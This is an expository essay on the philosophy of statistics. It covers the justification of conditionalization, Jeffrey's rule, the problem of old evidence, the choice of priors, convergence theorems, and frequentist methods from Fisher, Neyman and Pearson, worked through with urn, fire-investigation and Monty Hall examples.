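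Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in the theorem. Pettigrew and Briggs had also claimed that no alternative beats a conditionalizing combination. But conditionalization puts no limit on what people do when they learn something to which they gave probability 0. Someone might give arson a probability of 0 and plan to become certain that a cigarette caused the fire if they learn it was arson. This counts as conditionalizing, but planning to become certain of arson instead is more accurate if it was arson and equally accurate otherwise. Nielsen repaired the argument by requiring people to become certain of whatever they learn. Every combination that fails to conditionalize is then again less accurate in all cases than some combination that nothing beats.

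### Whether the rule binds someone who already has the evidence

All these arguments evaluate a plan before the evidence arrives. Suppose the investigator planned to move to 0.8 on seeing the cigarette end, has now seen it, and finds that 0.6 seems right. Criticizing the investigator for moving to 0.6 instead requires the further premise that people should carry out their plans when nothing unforeseen has happened. The same premise appears in theories that start from choices, such as Savage's. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) describes conditionalization as the only updating rule that always makes later choices agree with earlier plans. Anyone who doubts that later choices must agree with earlier plans will therefore doubt conditionalization too.

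Pettigrew and Briggs accept the limit and illustrate it with cinema tickets. Someone buys tickets in the morning, changes their mind in the afternoon, and sells them to a friend at a small loss. They would certainly have been richer had they done nothing, but changing one's mind is not irrational. David Christensen made a similar point about bets in 1991. A bookmaker can profit for certain from a married couple who disagree about H, by selling a bet on H to one and buying it from the other, yet neither spouse is irrational. A person's past and present selves may disagree in the same way.

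Pettigrew has since tried to close the gap in a blog post, *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), which considers someone who already knows E. Pettigrew argues that this person should choose the belief with the best average accuracy across the possibilities that E leaves open. The investigator's weights for those are 0.4 for "H and E" and 0.1 for "E without H", so the investigator should choose the degree of belief in H, x, that minimizes 0.4 × (1 − x)² + 0.1 × x², which is again 0.8.

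Dmitri Gallow objected that a person who cares only about accuracy has no reason to ignore the possibilities that the evidence rules out, since respecting the evidence is a separate aim. Pettigrew replies that such a person cares about how accurate they actually are, and the evidence has shown that they are not in those other cases. This seems right. But the calculation still uses yesterday's 0.4 and 0.1 as weights, and an investigator who now thinks those numbers were unreasonable has no obvious reason to use them.

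Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that conditionalizing is a bad plan but a good disposition. We judge a plan by how well things would go if we carried it out, and then other things would be true besides E. Horowitz imagines that you will buy a red or a spotted salamander, always choosing the kind you expect to buy, or tossing a coin if you have no view. You learn only that the pet is a salamander. A belief of 1/2 in red seems reasonable, but a plan to become certain that it is red would be perfectly accurate, because the certainty would make it true. Conditionalizing is still a good disposition because someone who is sure that a pet lizard would be green, learns that the pet is a lizard and then believes that it is blue has failed by their own standards. Meeting those standards does not require them to foresee anything they haven't learned.

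I think the disagreement is about P(H|E). If the investigator still thinks, after the search, that H has probability 0.8 given E, and is now certain of E, the ordinary rules of probability require P(H) = 0.8, without any principle about keeping plans. To stay at 0.6, they must have changed P(H|E). They may have a reason, such as having just realized that cigarette ends often turn up in that household's sofa, but then they have learned or worked out something besides E. The arguments don't rule out revising P(H|E) without such a reason. At most, they prove that nobody should plan to do so.

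### Evidence and how it arrives: the Monty Hall problem

The rule applies to exactly what a person learns, and this is easy to get wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to show a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. He opens door 3. Should the contestant switch to door 2?

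If the contestant conditionalizes on "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 each get 1/2, and switching makes no difference. But they have also learned that the host opened door 3. The probability of that was 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, because he could have opened door 2, and 1 if it is behind door 2. Each door started at 1/3, so

P(car behind 2 | host opens 3) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 2/3.

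In 300 games, the car would be behind each door about 100 times. The host would open door 3 in about 50 of the games where the car is behind door 1, and in all of the games where it is behind door 2. Switching therefore wins in about 100 of the 150 games in which he opens door 3.

The answer depends on how the host behaves, even though the contestant sees the same goat:

| The host's habit | P(opens 3, shows goat), car behind 1 | P(opens 3, shows goat), car behind 2 | P(car behind 2), given that he does |
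|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the car, otherwise chooses at random | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Avoids the car, opens door 3 whenever he can | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Avoids the car, opens door 3 only when he must | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random, not knowing where the car is | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A contestant who knows that the host avoids the car, but not how he chooses between two goats, must also assign a probability to that choice. If the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 3, switching wins with probability 1 / (1 + q), where q is the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. This is never below 1/2, so switching never lowers the contestant's chance of winning.

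Hutchison (1999) treats puzzles like this as evidence that the standard reading of conditional probability is "dramatically unsatisfactory". A milder diagnosis is that the contestant used the wrong E. Greaves and Wallace assume that the candidates for E form a list on which exactly one item is true. "The car is not behind door 2" and "the car is not behind door 3" can both be true, so they don't form such a list. "The host opens door 2" and "the host opens door 3" do, and with them the rule gives the right answer. This also supports Horowitz's point that E and learning E are different claims.

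The remaining difficulty is practical. To conditionalize correctly, people need probabilities for the ways the evidence might have reached them, and they often don't know these. For example, if an insurance company's expert reports a cigarette end, the investigator should ask whether the expert would also have reported a burnt socket.

### Uncertain evidence

Often evidence makes a claim more probable without making it certain. Suppose that the investigator sees only a blurred photograph of the sofa, which raises P(E) from 0.5 to 0.9. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. The new probability of H is an average of the old conditional probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities of E and not-E. The table of possibilities gives P(H|E) = 0.8 and P(H|not E) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so

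new P(H) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

When the new P(E) is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) gives the general version for any finite list of exclusive possibilities and states its assumption that the evidence does not change the conditional probabilities. A photograph that also showed a burnt socket would violate this assumption, because it would lower P(H|E).

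Jeffrey's rule takes the new P(E) as given. The investigator's value of 0.9 combines the photograph with what the investigator thought before, so a colleague who began with P(E) = 0.1 should not jump to 0.9 on seeing the same photograph. The photograph raised the investigator's odds on E from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a Bayes factor of 9. The same factor raises the colleague's odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5. Expressing uncertain evidence as a Bayes factor separates the photograph's effect from earlier opinions, though someone still has to judge the factor.

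The accuracy arguments don't all favour Jeffrey's rule. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) derived ordinary conditionalization from the aim of minimizing inaccuracy, but found that Jeffrey's rule conflicts with that aim. If we fix P(E) at 0.9 and use the investigator's old probabilities to find the beliefs with the smallest expected squared error over the four possibilities in the table, we get 0.6 for "H and E", 0.3 for "E without H", 0 for "H without E" and 0.1 for neither. P(H) is then 0.6, and P(H|E) has fallen from 0.8 to 2/3 because of a photograph that had no bearing on it. The investigator has also become certain that, if the sofa held no cigarette end, a cigarette didn't start the fire. These results seem to me to count more against using expected squared error in this way than against Jeffrey's rule.

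*Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space* (May 2026) identifies a different limit. A person will get some decisions wrong whichever partial evidence they update on by Jeffrey's rule. For example, suppose an urn holds 60% red, 30% white and 10% black balls. A person who knows nothing about the urn gives each colour a probability of 1/3, and can then learn the true share of one colour. A bet on the next ball pays 12 for red, but loses 8 for white and 38 for black, so on average it gains 7.2 − 2.4 − 3.8 = 1.

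| Share the person learns | Probabilities of red, white and black by Jeffrey's rule | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Red, 60% | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | −2 |
| White, 30% | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | −11.5 |
| Black, 10% | 0.45, 0.10 is black's share, so 0.45 for white | −2 |

In the last row, red and white get 0.45 each and black gets 0.10. The person refuses a favourable bet in all three cases because the rule keeps their original even split between the colours they have not learned about. The paper proves that such decisions exist for any finite set of at least three possibilities. Following the rule faithfully therefore does not protect against a poor starting point until the evidence is complete, though this doesn't show that some other rule would do better on the same evidence.

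### Forgetting

Conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1, so it doesn't allow for forgetting. In a 1991 example from William Talbott, a person is certain at dinner that they are eating spaghetti. A year later, they can't remember that evening. If they ate spaghetti about one night in ten at the time, 0.1 is a sensible degree of belief that they had it that night, but conditionalization keeps the probability at 1.

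Suppose someone eats spaghetti for dinner and a year later has forgotten what they ate. A bookmaker could sell them a ticket at dinner for 1 that pays 1 if they ate spaghetti that night, then buy it back a year later for 0.10. They lose 0.90 for certain, yet their belief at each time fits the evidence they have. This is a good reason not to treat every Dutch book over time as proof of irrationality. It also limits how far people should trust their later opinions because, as Horowitz notes, we normally expect our future selves to be better informed, but not when we expect to forget something.

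Some Bayesians therefore drop the step from yesterday's beliefs to today's and instead require that a person's belief in H always equal an initial P(H|K), where K is everything they know now. This agrees with conditionalization as long as the person only gains knowledge. When they forget something, K shrinks and the probability can fall from 1 back to 0.1. The drawback is that the initial probabilities must describe a person with no evidence at all, a position nobody has ever been in.

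### Evidence older than the theory

Astronomers had known for decades that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists regard this as strong evidence for the theory. The American philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that conditionalization seems unable to explain why. If E is already certain, then P(E) = 1 and P(E|H) = 1, so

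P(H|E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H).

Old evidence apparently can't raise the probability of anything.

Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that what Einstein learned in 1915 was a different fact, T, that his theory implies the known orbit. Suppose that a physicist gave the theory a probability of 0.1 before the calculation. If the theory is true and implies a definite figure, the figure must be the observed one, so P(T|H) is about 1. A false theory would match only by luck, with a probability of perhaps 0.05. Learning T then raises the probability of the theory to

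0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69.

This requires the physicist to be unsure of a mathematical fact. The standard rules forbid that, just as they forbid being unsure of the 1000th decimal of π, so Garber had to relax them. His solution also fits Einstein better than it fits a student who hears about the theory and Mercury's orbit in the same lecture, because the student never knew the theory without also knowing T.

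Another approach is to ask what probability the theory would have had for someone who did not know about Mercury's orbit. This explains why the student should count the orbit as evidence, and it is close to what statisticians do when they calculate P(E|H) for data they have already seen. But it can be hard to say what such a person would believe, because physicists who had never heard of Mercury's anomaly might have had different views about Newton's theory and about which alternatives deserved attention.

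Conditionalization can only revise a probability that a hypothesis already has, and general relativity had none before anyone had thought of it. One proposal for adding a hypothesis is to keep the odds among the old ones. Suppose an investigator gives 0.6 to a cigarette and 0.4 to an electrical fault as the cause of a fire, then thinks of arson and gives it 0.2. The first two fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their odds at 3 to 2. That is reasonable if arson has no special connection with either of them, but an arsonist might have planted the cigarette end, so the investigator must also reassess the evidence. The proposal also doesn't determine whether arson should get 0.2 or 0.02.

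## Where prior probabilities come from

Conditionalization revises existing probabilities, so somebody has to supply the first ones. Neyman's second complaint in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* was that statisticians seldom know the prior, even when a parameter has one. Some had therefore chosen one by intuition, often a flat one. Neyman objected that probabilities calculated from an invented prior may not match the long-run frequency of true claims.

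The choice can matter a great deal. Eight red and four white balls from the urn give a Bayes factor of 29.6 in favour of type A (70% red) over type B (30% red), and the posterior still depends on where a person starts:

| Prior odds on A | Posterior odds on A | Posterior probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 29.6 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 to 9 | 3.3 to 1 | 0.77 |
| 1 to 99 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.23 |

Suppose the urns come from a warehouse where 1 in 100 is type A, and a statistician who doesn't know this assumes that half are. If the twelve draws were repeated with 10,000 urns from the warehouse, about 23 type A urns and 77 type B urns would yield exactly 8 red balls. The statistician would assign each of these urns a probability of 0.97 of being type A, but only about 23% of them would be.

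Gelman notes in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) that Bayesian results automatically have the correct frequencies when averaged over the assumed prior. If half the urns in the warehouse were type A, the announcement would be right 97% of the time. But this only helps someone who knows the proportions in the warehouse. A fixed claim is not drawn from any such collection, so its prior needs some other justification.

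### The principle of indifference

The oldest way to set prior probabilities is to give all possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Laplace relied on this idea, which the economist John Maynard Keynes later named the principle of indifference. It works well for a die, whose faces are physically alike. For a house fire, though, the result depends on how someone lists the possible causes. If the list is "a cigarette" and "something else", the cigarette gets 1/2, but if it is "a cigarette", "an electrical fault" and "arson", the cigarette gets 1/3. Skillful Reasoning's *The Problem of the Priors* reports that there is no agreed way to resolve such contradictions.

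George Boole made a similar objection in *The Laws of Thought* (1854). Someone who doesn't know the proportions of red and white balls in a very large urn could treat every possible number of red balls as equally probable, as Laplace did, or every way of colouring the individual balls as equally probable. Suppose they draw 100 balls without putting them back, and all are red. If every number of red balls was equally probable, the next ball is red with probability 101/102. If every colouring was equally probable, each ball's colour is like a separate coin toss, so the first 100 provide no information about the next one, and the probability is still 1/2. Boole thought that a method with such arbitrary results could not be a sound basis for inference.

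Fisher's objection concerned continuous quantities. Let p be the share of red balls in an urn. If all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally probable, the probability that p is above 1/2 is 0.5. But p² is also meaningful, as the probability of drawing two red balls in a row when the first is put back. If instead all values of p² are equally probable, the probability that p is above 1/2 is 0.75, because p is above 1/2 exactly when p² is above 1/4. Someone who knows nothing about p knows nothing about p² either, so ignorance does not determine which of the two should have the flat prior. Fisher made this point in 1922 using an angle, θ, defined by sin θ = 2p − 1.

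### Rules that don't depend on the scale

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys published a rule that gives the same prior beliefs whichever scale is used for the parameter. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish a value of the parameter from nearby values. For one draw from the urn, the information about p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Applying the rule to p² and converting the result back to p gives the same prior, as does treating all values of Fisher's angle as equally probable.

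Twelve draws remove most of the difference between these priors:

| Prior | P(p above 1/2) before the draws | After 8 red and 4 white |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in p | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Flat in p² | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Jeffreys' rule | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The weakness of Jeffreys' rule is that its prior depends on the experiment. Suppose someone had planned to keep drawing until the fourth white ball appeared, and this happened on the twelfth draw. The rule then gives a different prior, and the same 8 red and 4 white balls lead to a probability of about 0.91 instead of 0.88. This is a weakness because a person's plan for when to stop has no bearing on what they knew about the urn before the first draw.

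Jeffreys' rule can also give poor results for models with several parameters. José-Miguel Bernardo proposed reference priors in 1979 to deal with this. A reference prior is the one with the largest expected change from prior to posterior over many repetitions of the experiment. For a single parameter, it usually agrees with Jeffreys' rule. When there are several, statisticians must first rank them by importance, so two people with the same knowledge who ask different questions about the same data may need different priors.

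Rules of this kind often produce an improper prior, whose total area is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. The posterior may still be one. A prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) gives a valid posterior after 8 red and 4 white balls, but after 12 red and no white, the area under the posterior curve is also infinite, and the calculation gives no answer. The blogger kiwamizamurai (2026) counts at least five non-equivalent meanings of "uninformative" in *What does a noninformative prior actually mean?*.

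Edwin Jaynes's maximum entropy method picks the distribution that spreads probability most evenly, as measured by entropy, while fitting what is known. In Jaynes's best-known example, all that anyone knows about a die is that its rolls average 4.5 instead of 3.5. The maximum entropy probabilities for faces 1 to 6 are then about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. Without the average, the method gives every face 1/6. It therefore has the same problems as the principle of indifference, because the answer depends on the list of possibilities or, for a continuous quantity, on the scale. It also needs a known constraint such as an average, and fire investigators seldom have one for the cause of a particular fire.

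Even a flat prior that seems harmless can lead to overconfidence. Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, say that flat or weak priors lead to terrible inferences. Suppose a trial's estimate of a drug's benefit is one standard error above zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error. With a flat prior, the probability of a real benefit is 0.84, or odds of more than 5 to 1. Yet if the drug did nothing, about a third of trials would give an estimate at least that far from zero in either direction. In his post *the rise and fall of bayesian statistics* (2025), Gelman admits that his own textbooks use flat priors all the time and that he "wouldn't really believe" the results.

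A statistician can also choose a prior because it gives results with good long-run properties, such as intervals that capture the true value at the stated rate. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) observes that such a prior represents an understanding of the model instead of knowledge about the parameter, and asks whether someone who uses it is still a Bayesian. In 2013 the statistician Bradley Efron called Bayesian inference without prior information "the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference" (quoted in Martin, Prim and colleagues, *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, 2026).

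### Openly personal priors

Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Their opponents reply that this permits absurd opinions. The philosopher Patrick Suppes imagined a man who has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and never found them rotten. The man could give a probability of 2/3 to finding them rotten next time without breaking any rule of probability.

Titelbaum (2022) points out in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism* that subjective Bayesians may also require people to respect known frequencies and chances, which would rule out the grape buyer's opinion. Titelbaum adds that a prior can reflect a discipline's shared practices or a considered preference for simple theories, so it need not be a whim. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that a prior needs stronger reasons, such as those a geneticist has for saying that two parents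 with one copy each of a gene have a 1/2 probability of having a child who also has one copy. Mendel's theory and the data behind it support that number. Sober does not count feeling sure as a reason of this kind.

Priors are also hard to specify in practice, because people do not have a precise distribution in mind for the effect of a drug, or for the thirty parameters of an economic model. In *philosophy of bayesian statistics my reactions to senn* (2012), Gelman agrees with the statistician Stephen Senn that de Finetti's purely personal approach is impossible to carry out. Gelman asks why people who could write down their prior couldn't also look at the data and write down their posterior. Bayes' theorem is useful because people find the posterior harder to judge than the prior, but the prior is not easy to judge either.

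*bayprior* (2026) describes software that helps experts turn their opinions into a prior, combines the opinions of several experts, and checks whether the data conflict with the resulting prior. For example, suppose someone gives type A only 1 chance in 100. Before the draws, this person should expect 8 or more red balls in 12 about 1 time in 60. If 8 turn up, either something unusual has happened or the prior was poor. The check can't distinguish between these, and a person who changes the prior after seeing the conflict has used the data twice.

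### Priors built from earlier data

Earlier data can replace some of the guesswork. Suppose that last month someone drew 40 balls from what may be the same urn, and 28 were red. A statistician who is sure it is the same urn can add these to the new draws. If there is doubt, a common method is to raise the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 makes the 40 old draws count as 20, of which 14 were red. Somebody still has to choose the power, or a prior for it. *From priors to performance* (2026) shows that such methods can make studies more efficient, but calls the dependence of results on the chosen prior a major issue in applied Bayesian work. The old data may also be misleading, since scientists are more likely to publish studies that found an effect.

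Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied how physicists choose priors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that detectors pick up when black holes collide. For the first few collisions, physicists had little evidence about the masses and spins of the black holes, so they used nearly flat priors. When they tested the effect of this choice, they found that their estimates of the spins and the ratio of the two masses depended most on the prior, because these have the least effect on the signal.

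Once the physicists had observed enough collisions to estimate how spins and masses are distributed among them, they used this distribution as the prior for each collision. The original analysis of a collision recorded on 29 July 2017 had excluded an effective spin of zero. With the new prior, zero was consistent with the data, and the estimated mass was also lower. Miller and colleagues, who reanalysed the spins in 2020, concluded that the default priors had made physicists consistently overestimate how large the spins were. Physicists found this error by observing more collisions. Estimating a prior this way requires many similar cases and assumptions about how they resemble one another.

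### Reporting a range of priors

Another approach, called sensitivity analysis, is to publish the results for several priors so that readers can see whether the conclusion changes. For two hypotheses, the Bayes factor alone is often enough, because readers can combine it with their own prior. With a Bayes factor of 29.6, type A has a posterior probability above 1/2 for anyone whose prior for it was above about 0.03, and above 0.95 for anyone whose prior was above about 0.39.

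*A Subjective Bayesian Approach to Address Unchecked Assumptions in a Causal Analysis* (2026) applies this idea to studies that estimate a cause's effect without an experiment. These estimates depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. The method calculates the minimum prior probability a reader must give to all the assumptions being true for the analysis to rule out an effect of zero. A reader whose prior is lower should not accept that conclusion. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2026) describe a program, *priorsense*, that makes a more general check by strengthening or weakening the prior slightly to see how far the posterior moves.

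A sensitivity analysis covers only the priors that somebody chose to include. If it includes every prior between 0 and 1, every posterior is possible too. Priors are also not always the main source of disagreement. Several people have published Bayesian odds on whether the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory or spread naturally from animals. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) reports that these odds vary widely, mostly because of a few extremely large likelihood factors. Changing only the priors would miss most of that uncertainty.

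### The probability of a universal law

A flat prior gives probability 0 to laws that allow no exceptions. Let p be the share of ravens that are black, with all values from 0 to 1 equally probable. The law that all ravens are black means that p is exactly 1, and any single exact value has probability 0 under this prior. Observing more black ravens cannot raise that probability. After 100 black ravens and no others, the probability that the next is black is 101/102, or about 0.99. The probability that the next 100 are all black is 101/201, or about 0.5, and for the next million it is about 0.0001. Someone with this prior is certain that an endless series would contain an exception, despite being almost certain that the next raven is black.

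Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed in 1921 that scientists should give laws a prior probability above 0. Suppose a person gives 0.1 to "all ravens are black" and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over all values of p. The 100 black ravens are certain if the law is true and have probability 1/101 under the flat part of the prior, so the Bayes factor is 101 and the probability of the law rises to about 0.92. Each law in an endless list can have a probability above 0, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but it is difficult to decide which laws should come early in the list. Wrinch and Jeffreys put simple laws first.

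The philosopher Karl Popper disagreed. He argued that a bold, simple law makes definite claims about many cases, so it has more ways to be wrong than a vague one and should be less probable. He thought scientists should want theories that say a lot and survive severe tests, rather than probable ones. He also pointed out that evidence can't change the odds between two theories that both predict it, a result he called "shattering". Martin and colleagues adapt one of his examples, comparing the theory that all swans are white with the theory that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. If people look for swans only in Raleigh, the odds will never change.

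It is less damaging than he thought. Seeing white swans in Raleigh is indeed no reason to prefer either theory, and someone who looks for swans elsewhere will soon settle the matter. But most people would reject the Raleigh theory without looking, and a Bayesian can represent this only by giving that theory a low prior. Bayes' theorem does not explain why simple theories deserve higher priors.

### When evidence overrides the prior

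Many Bayesians reply that enough evidence makes the prior unimportant. This happens quickly with the urn. To reach a probability above 0.95 for type A, a person who starts at odds of 1 to 1 needs to see four more red balls than white, and a person who starts at 1 to 99 needs nine more. If the urn is type A, the second person needs about a dozen more draws than the first on average.

Mathematicians have proved several general theorems of this kind. Joseph Doob showed in 1949 that, with probability 1, a person's posterior closes in on the true value of a parameter as the data accumulate. The theorem requires a correct statistical model and data that would reveal the value exactly if they continued forever. But the probability of 1 is calculated from the person's own prior. For example, someone who is certain that the urn is type B meets Doob's conditions, but will stay certain even if it is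 type A.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people with different priors come to agree under certain conditions. If two people agree from the start about which events have probability 0 and conditionalize on the same evidence, both should be certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future events will shrink to zero. The condition about probability 0 matters in the raven example. Someone with a flat prior gives probability 0 to an endless run of black ravens, while someone who follows Wrinch and Jeffreys gives it at least 0.1. If every raven they see is black, they will come to agree about the next raven, but the first will remain certain that the run will end, while the second will become nearly certain that it won't.

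When each observation has only finitely many possible results, as with draws from an urn, David Freedman proved in 1963 that the posterior closes in on the truth unless the prior excludes the true value and everything near it. Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that the posterior can fail to do this in larger problems. Suppose an astronomer repeatedly measures a star's position with an instrument, knowing only that its errors are equally common in either direction. The astronomer needs a prior for both the position and the possible patterns of errors. Diaconis and Freedman constructed a prior that looks reasonable and a pattern of errors for which the posterior becomes more concentrated as data accumulate, but keeps swinging between two wrong positions. Doob's theorem still holds, because the prior gives such patterns a total probability of 0.

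Even where the theorems apply, they may not show how much evidence is needed for opinions to converge. Titelbaum notes that one can calculate how soon this will probably happen in simple sampling, but that the more general theorems may provide no such limit. Given any finite evidence that doesn't settle a hypothesis, one can reach any posterior by choosing a suitable prior. The theorems also assume that the likelihoods are right. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the influence of the prior shrinks as the sample grows, which makes a wrong model the more troublesome error in ordinary statistical problems. For a claim about one house fire, the only evidence there will ever be may be a cigarette end, a burnt socket and two witnesses.

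### Choices in frequentist analyses

Bayesians often point out that frequentists make choices too, and that a prior at least makes one of them explicit. Linnemann and Wüthrich call the hidden choices "structural priors". Physicists reported the first direct detection of gravitational waves, made in 2015, in frequentist terms, partly, Linnemann and Wüthrich suggest, to avoid arguments about priors. But the main search looked for signals with the shapes that general relativity predicts, so it still assumed a good deal about the signals.

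Choices in the analysis can also change a frequentist result. *P-hacking & Evidence* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a researcher who makes five yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to drop unusual cases, which produce 32 possible analyses. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. This calculation treats the analyses as independent. They use the same data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

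The reply shows that frequentist methods involve judgement, but it doesn't make the two sides equal. A frequentist can choose one analysis before seeing the data, and if the model is right, the error rate then holds whatever the true value is. A Bayesian must also choose a model, can also try 32 versions of it, and needs a prior as well. Researchers can often test a model against the data, for example by checking whether about half the draws are red, but they have no such test of the prior for a single fixed claim. However, a frequentist error rate describes the method, and calculating the probability of the claim itself requires a prior.

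### High probabilities for false claims

Martin and colleagues warned in September 2026 that a false claim can get a high probability even when the statistical model is right. Suppose exactly half of the balls in an urn are red. The claim that the share of red lies outside the range from 0.49 to 0.51 is then false, but a flat prior gives it a probability of 0.98. After twelve draws its probability will still be at least 0.94, whatever colours turn up, because the claim covers many values that are roughly compatible with the draws, and their small probabilities add up. Balch and colleagues proved in 2019 that this problem is general, and called their result the false confidence theorem.

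As a safeguard, Martin and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty with possibility theory instead of probability. In their system, the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B, not their sum. Widening a claim to include more values therefore doesn't make it look well supported when each value is merely compatible with the evidence. A claim gets a positive degree of belief only if the evidence counts against its denial. Martin and colleagues also calibrate these measures so that conclusions drawn from them have guaranteed error rates in repeated use. However, the evidence may support neither a claim nor its denial, so the measures don't give a single fair price for a bet.

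A Bayesian could respond by changing the prior, giving a probability of 0.5 to a share of exactly one half and spreading the rest evenly over the other shares. The false claim then starts at 0.49 and falls to about 0.38 after 8 red and 4 white balls. With the flat prior, it falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. But the Bayesian would have to suspect beforehand that one half was a special value.

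## Frequentist methods that do without a probability of the hypothesis

Frequentists don't need a prior, because they don't calculate the probability of a hypothesis. They calculate how probable the data would be if a hypothesis were true, or how often a method gives a correct answer over repeated use. Fisher disagreed with Neyman and Pearson about what a scientist may conclude from such calculations.

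### Significance tests

Fisher (1935), in *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, used data on 30 convicted criminals who each had a twin brother. Of the 13 criminals with an identical twin, 10 had a brother who had also been convicted. Of the 17 with a fraternal twin, only 2 did. Fisher tested the hypothesis that the brothers in both groups were equally likely to have been convicted. If this is true, and given that 12 of the 30 brothers had convictions, every set of 12 brothers is equally likely to be the convicted ones. Only about 1 in 2,150 of these sets includes two or fewer fraternal twins, so the p-value is about 0.0005.

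A p-value is a probability of data, not of the hypothesis. Sprenger (2013), in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*, quotes Fisher's reasoning that after a result with a small p-value, either "an exceptionally rare chance has occurred" or the hypothesis is false. A large p-value does not support the hypothesis; it means only that the data have failed to discredit it.

It is hard to say what makes a result exceptional. With a fair coin, a run of ten heads is as likely as any other particular sequence of ten tosses. Like Laplace's letters that spell "Constantinople", the run counts against chance only because another cause, here a biased coin, would produce it much more often. Fisher's tests did not require a stated alternative, but people need at least a rough idea of one to decide which results are extreme.

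### Likelihood and the fiducial argument

Fisher thought uncertainty could be measured by things other than probability, and he proposed likelihood as a measure of rational belief when people reason from a sample to the population it came from. If draws from an urn give 8 red balls and 4 white ones, the likelihood of a share p of red balls is proportional to p^8 × (1 − p)^4. Without using a prior, we can compare the likelihoods of different shares and find that the likelihood is highest at p = 2/3 and about half as high at p = 1/2.

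But adding the likelihoods of different shares of red balls gives nothing useful, so the claim that most of the balls are red has no likelihood until someone decides how much weight to give each share above 1/2, and those weights would be a prior. The statistician Arthur Bowley, who opened the discussion of Fisher's paper, complained that the method supplied "only one-half of what we really need", since people want to know the chance that the true proportion lies within given limits. Some later statisticians, such as Richard Royall, accept this limitation and report only how strongly the data favour one exact hypothesis over another.

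Fisher had already tried to supply the missing probability in 1930 with what he called the fiducial argument. Suppose electrical components of a certain kind last for random times, and a component's chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on its age. Their average life, ψ, is unknown. A component lasts more than three times the average with probability e^(−3), or about 0.05, whatever the average is. So before anyone tests a component, there is a probability of about 0.05 that ψ will be less than a third of its observed lifetime.

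Suppose that a component lasts 10 hours. By the fiducial argument, the probability that ψ is below 3.3 hours is 0.05. Repeating this step with other multiples of the average gives a probability for every claim about ψ. For example, the probability that ψ is at most 10 hours is e^(−1), or about 0.37. Fisher seemed to have derived a posterior distribution for ψ without using a prior.

The fiducial argument fails when someone fills in the 10 hours. Until then, the lifetime varies from component to component, and the 0.05 describes how often it will exceed three times a fixed average. Once the lifetime is known, nothing in the statement about ψ varies, so its probability is 0 or 1 on Neyman's definition. If engineers also know that ψ cannot exceed 5 hours, the argument still gives a probability of about 0.86 to values above 5 hours. Fisher answered that the argument applies only when people know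 nothing about ψ beforehand, but that is an assumption about prior knowledge. In this example, a Bayesian using a prior proportional to 1/ψ would get exactly the same probabilities.

Dennis Lindley proved in 1958 that fiducial probabilities match those from some prior only in a restricted class of problems. In other problems, if someone derives the fiducial distribution from one reading and updates it on another by Bayes' theorem, swapping the readings can change the answer. Fisher also admitted that with counts, such as those of the convicted twins, the argument gives only an upper limit on a probability. He never gave a general definition of the method. Neyman called it "a conglomeration of mutually inconsistent assertions", and Fisher eventually confessed that he didn't yet understand what fiducial probability does.

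### Error rates and inductive behaviour

Neyman and Pearson assigned probabilities to the errors that result from following a rule for choosing between hypotheses. Suppose again that an urn is either type A, with 70% red balls, or type B, with 30%. Someone draws twelve balls, putting each one back, and announces "type A" if at least 7 are red. With a type B urn, this rule gives the wrong answer in about 3.9% of repetitions. With a type A urn, it gives the right answer in about 88%. Here type B is the hypothesis tested, 3.9% is the significance level, and 88% is the test's power, the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false.

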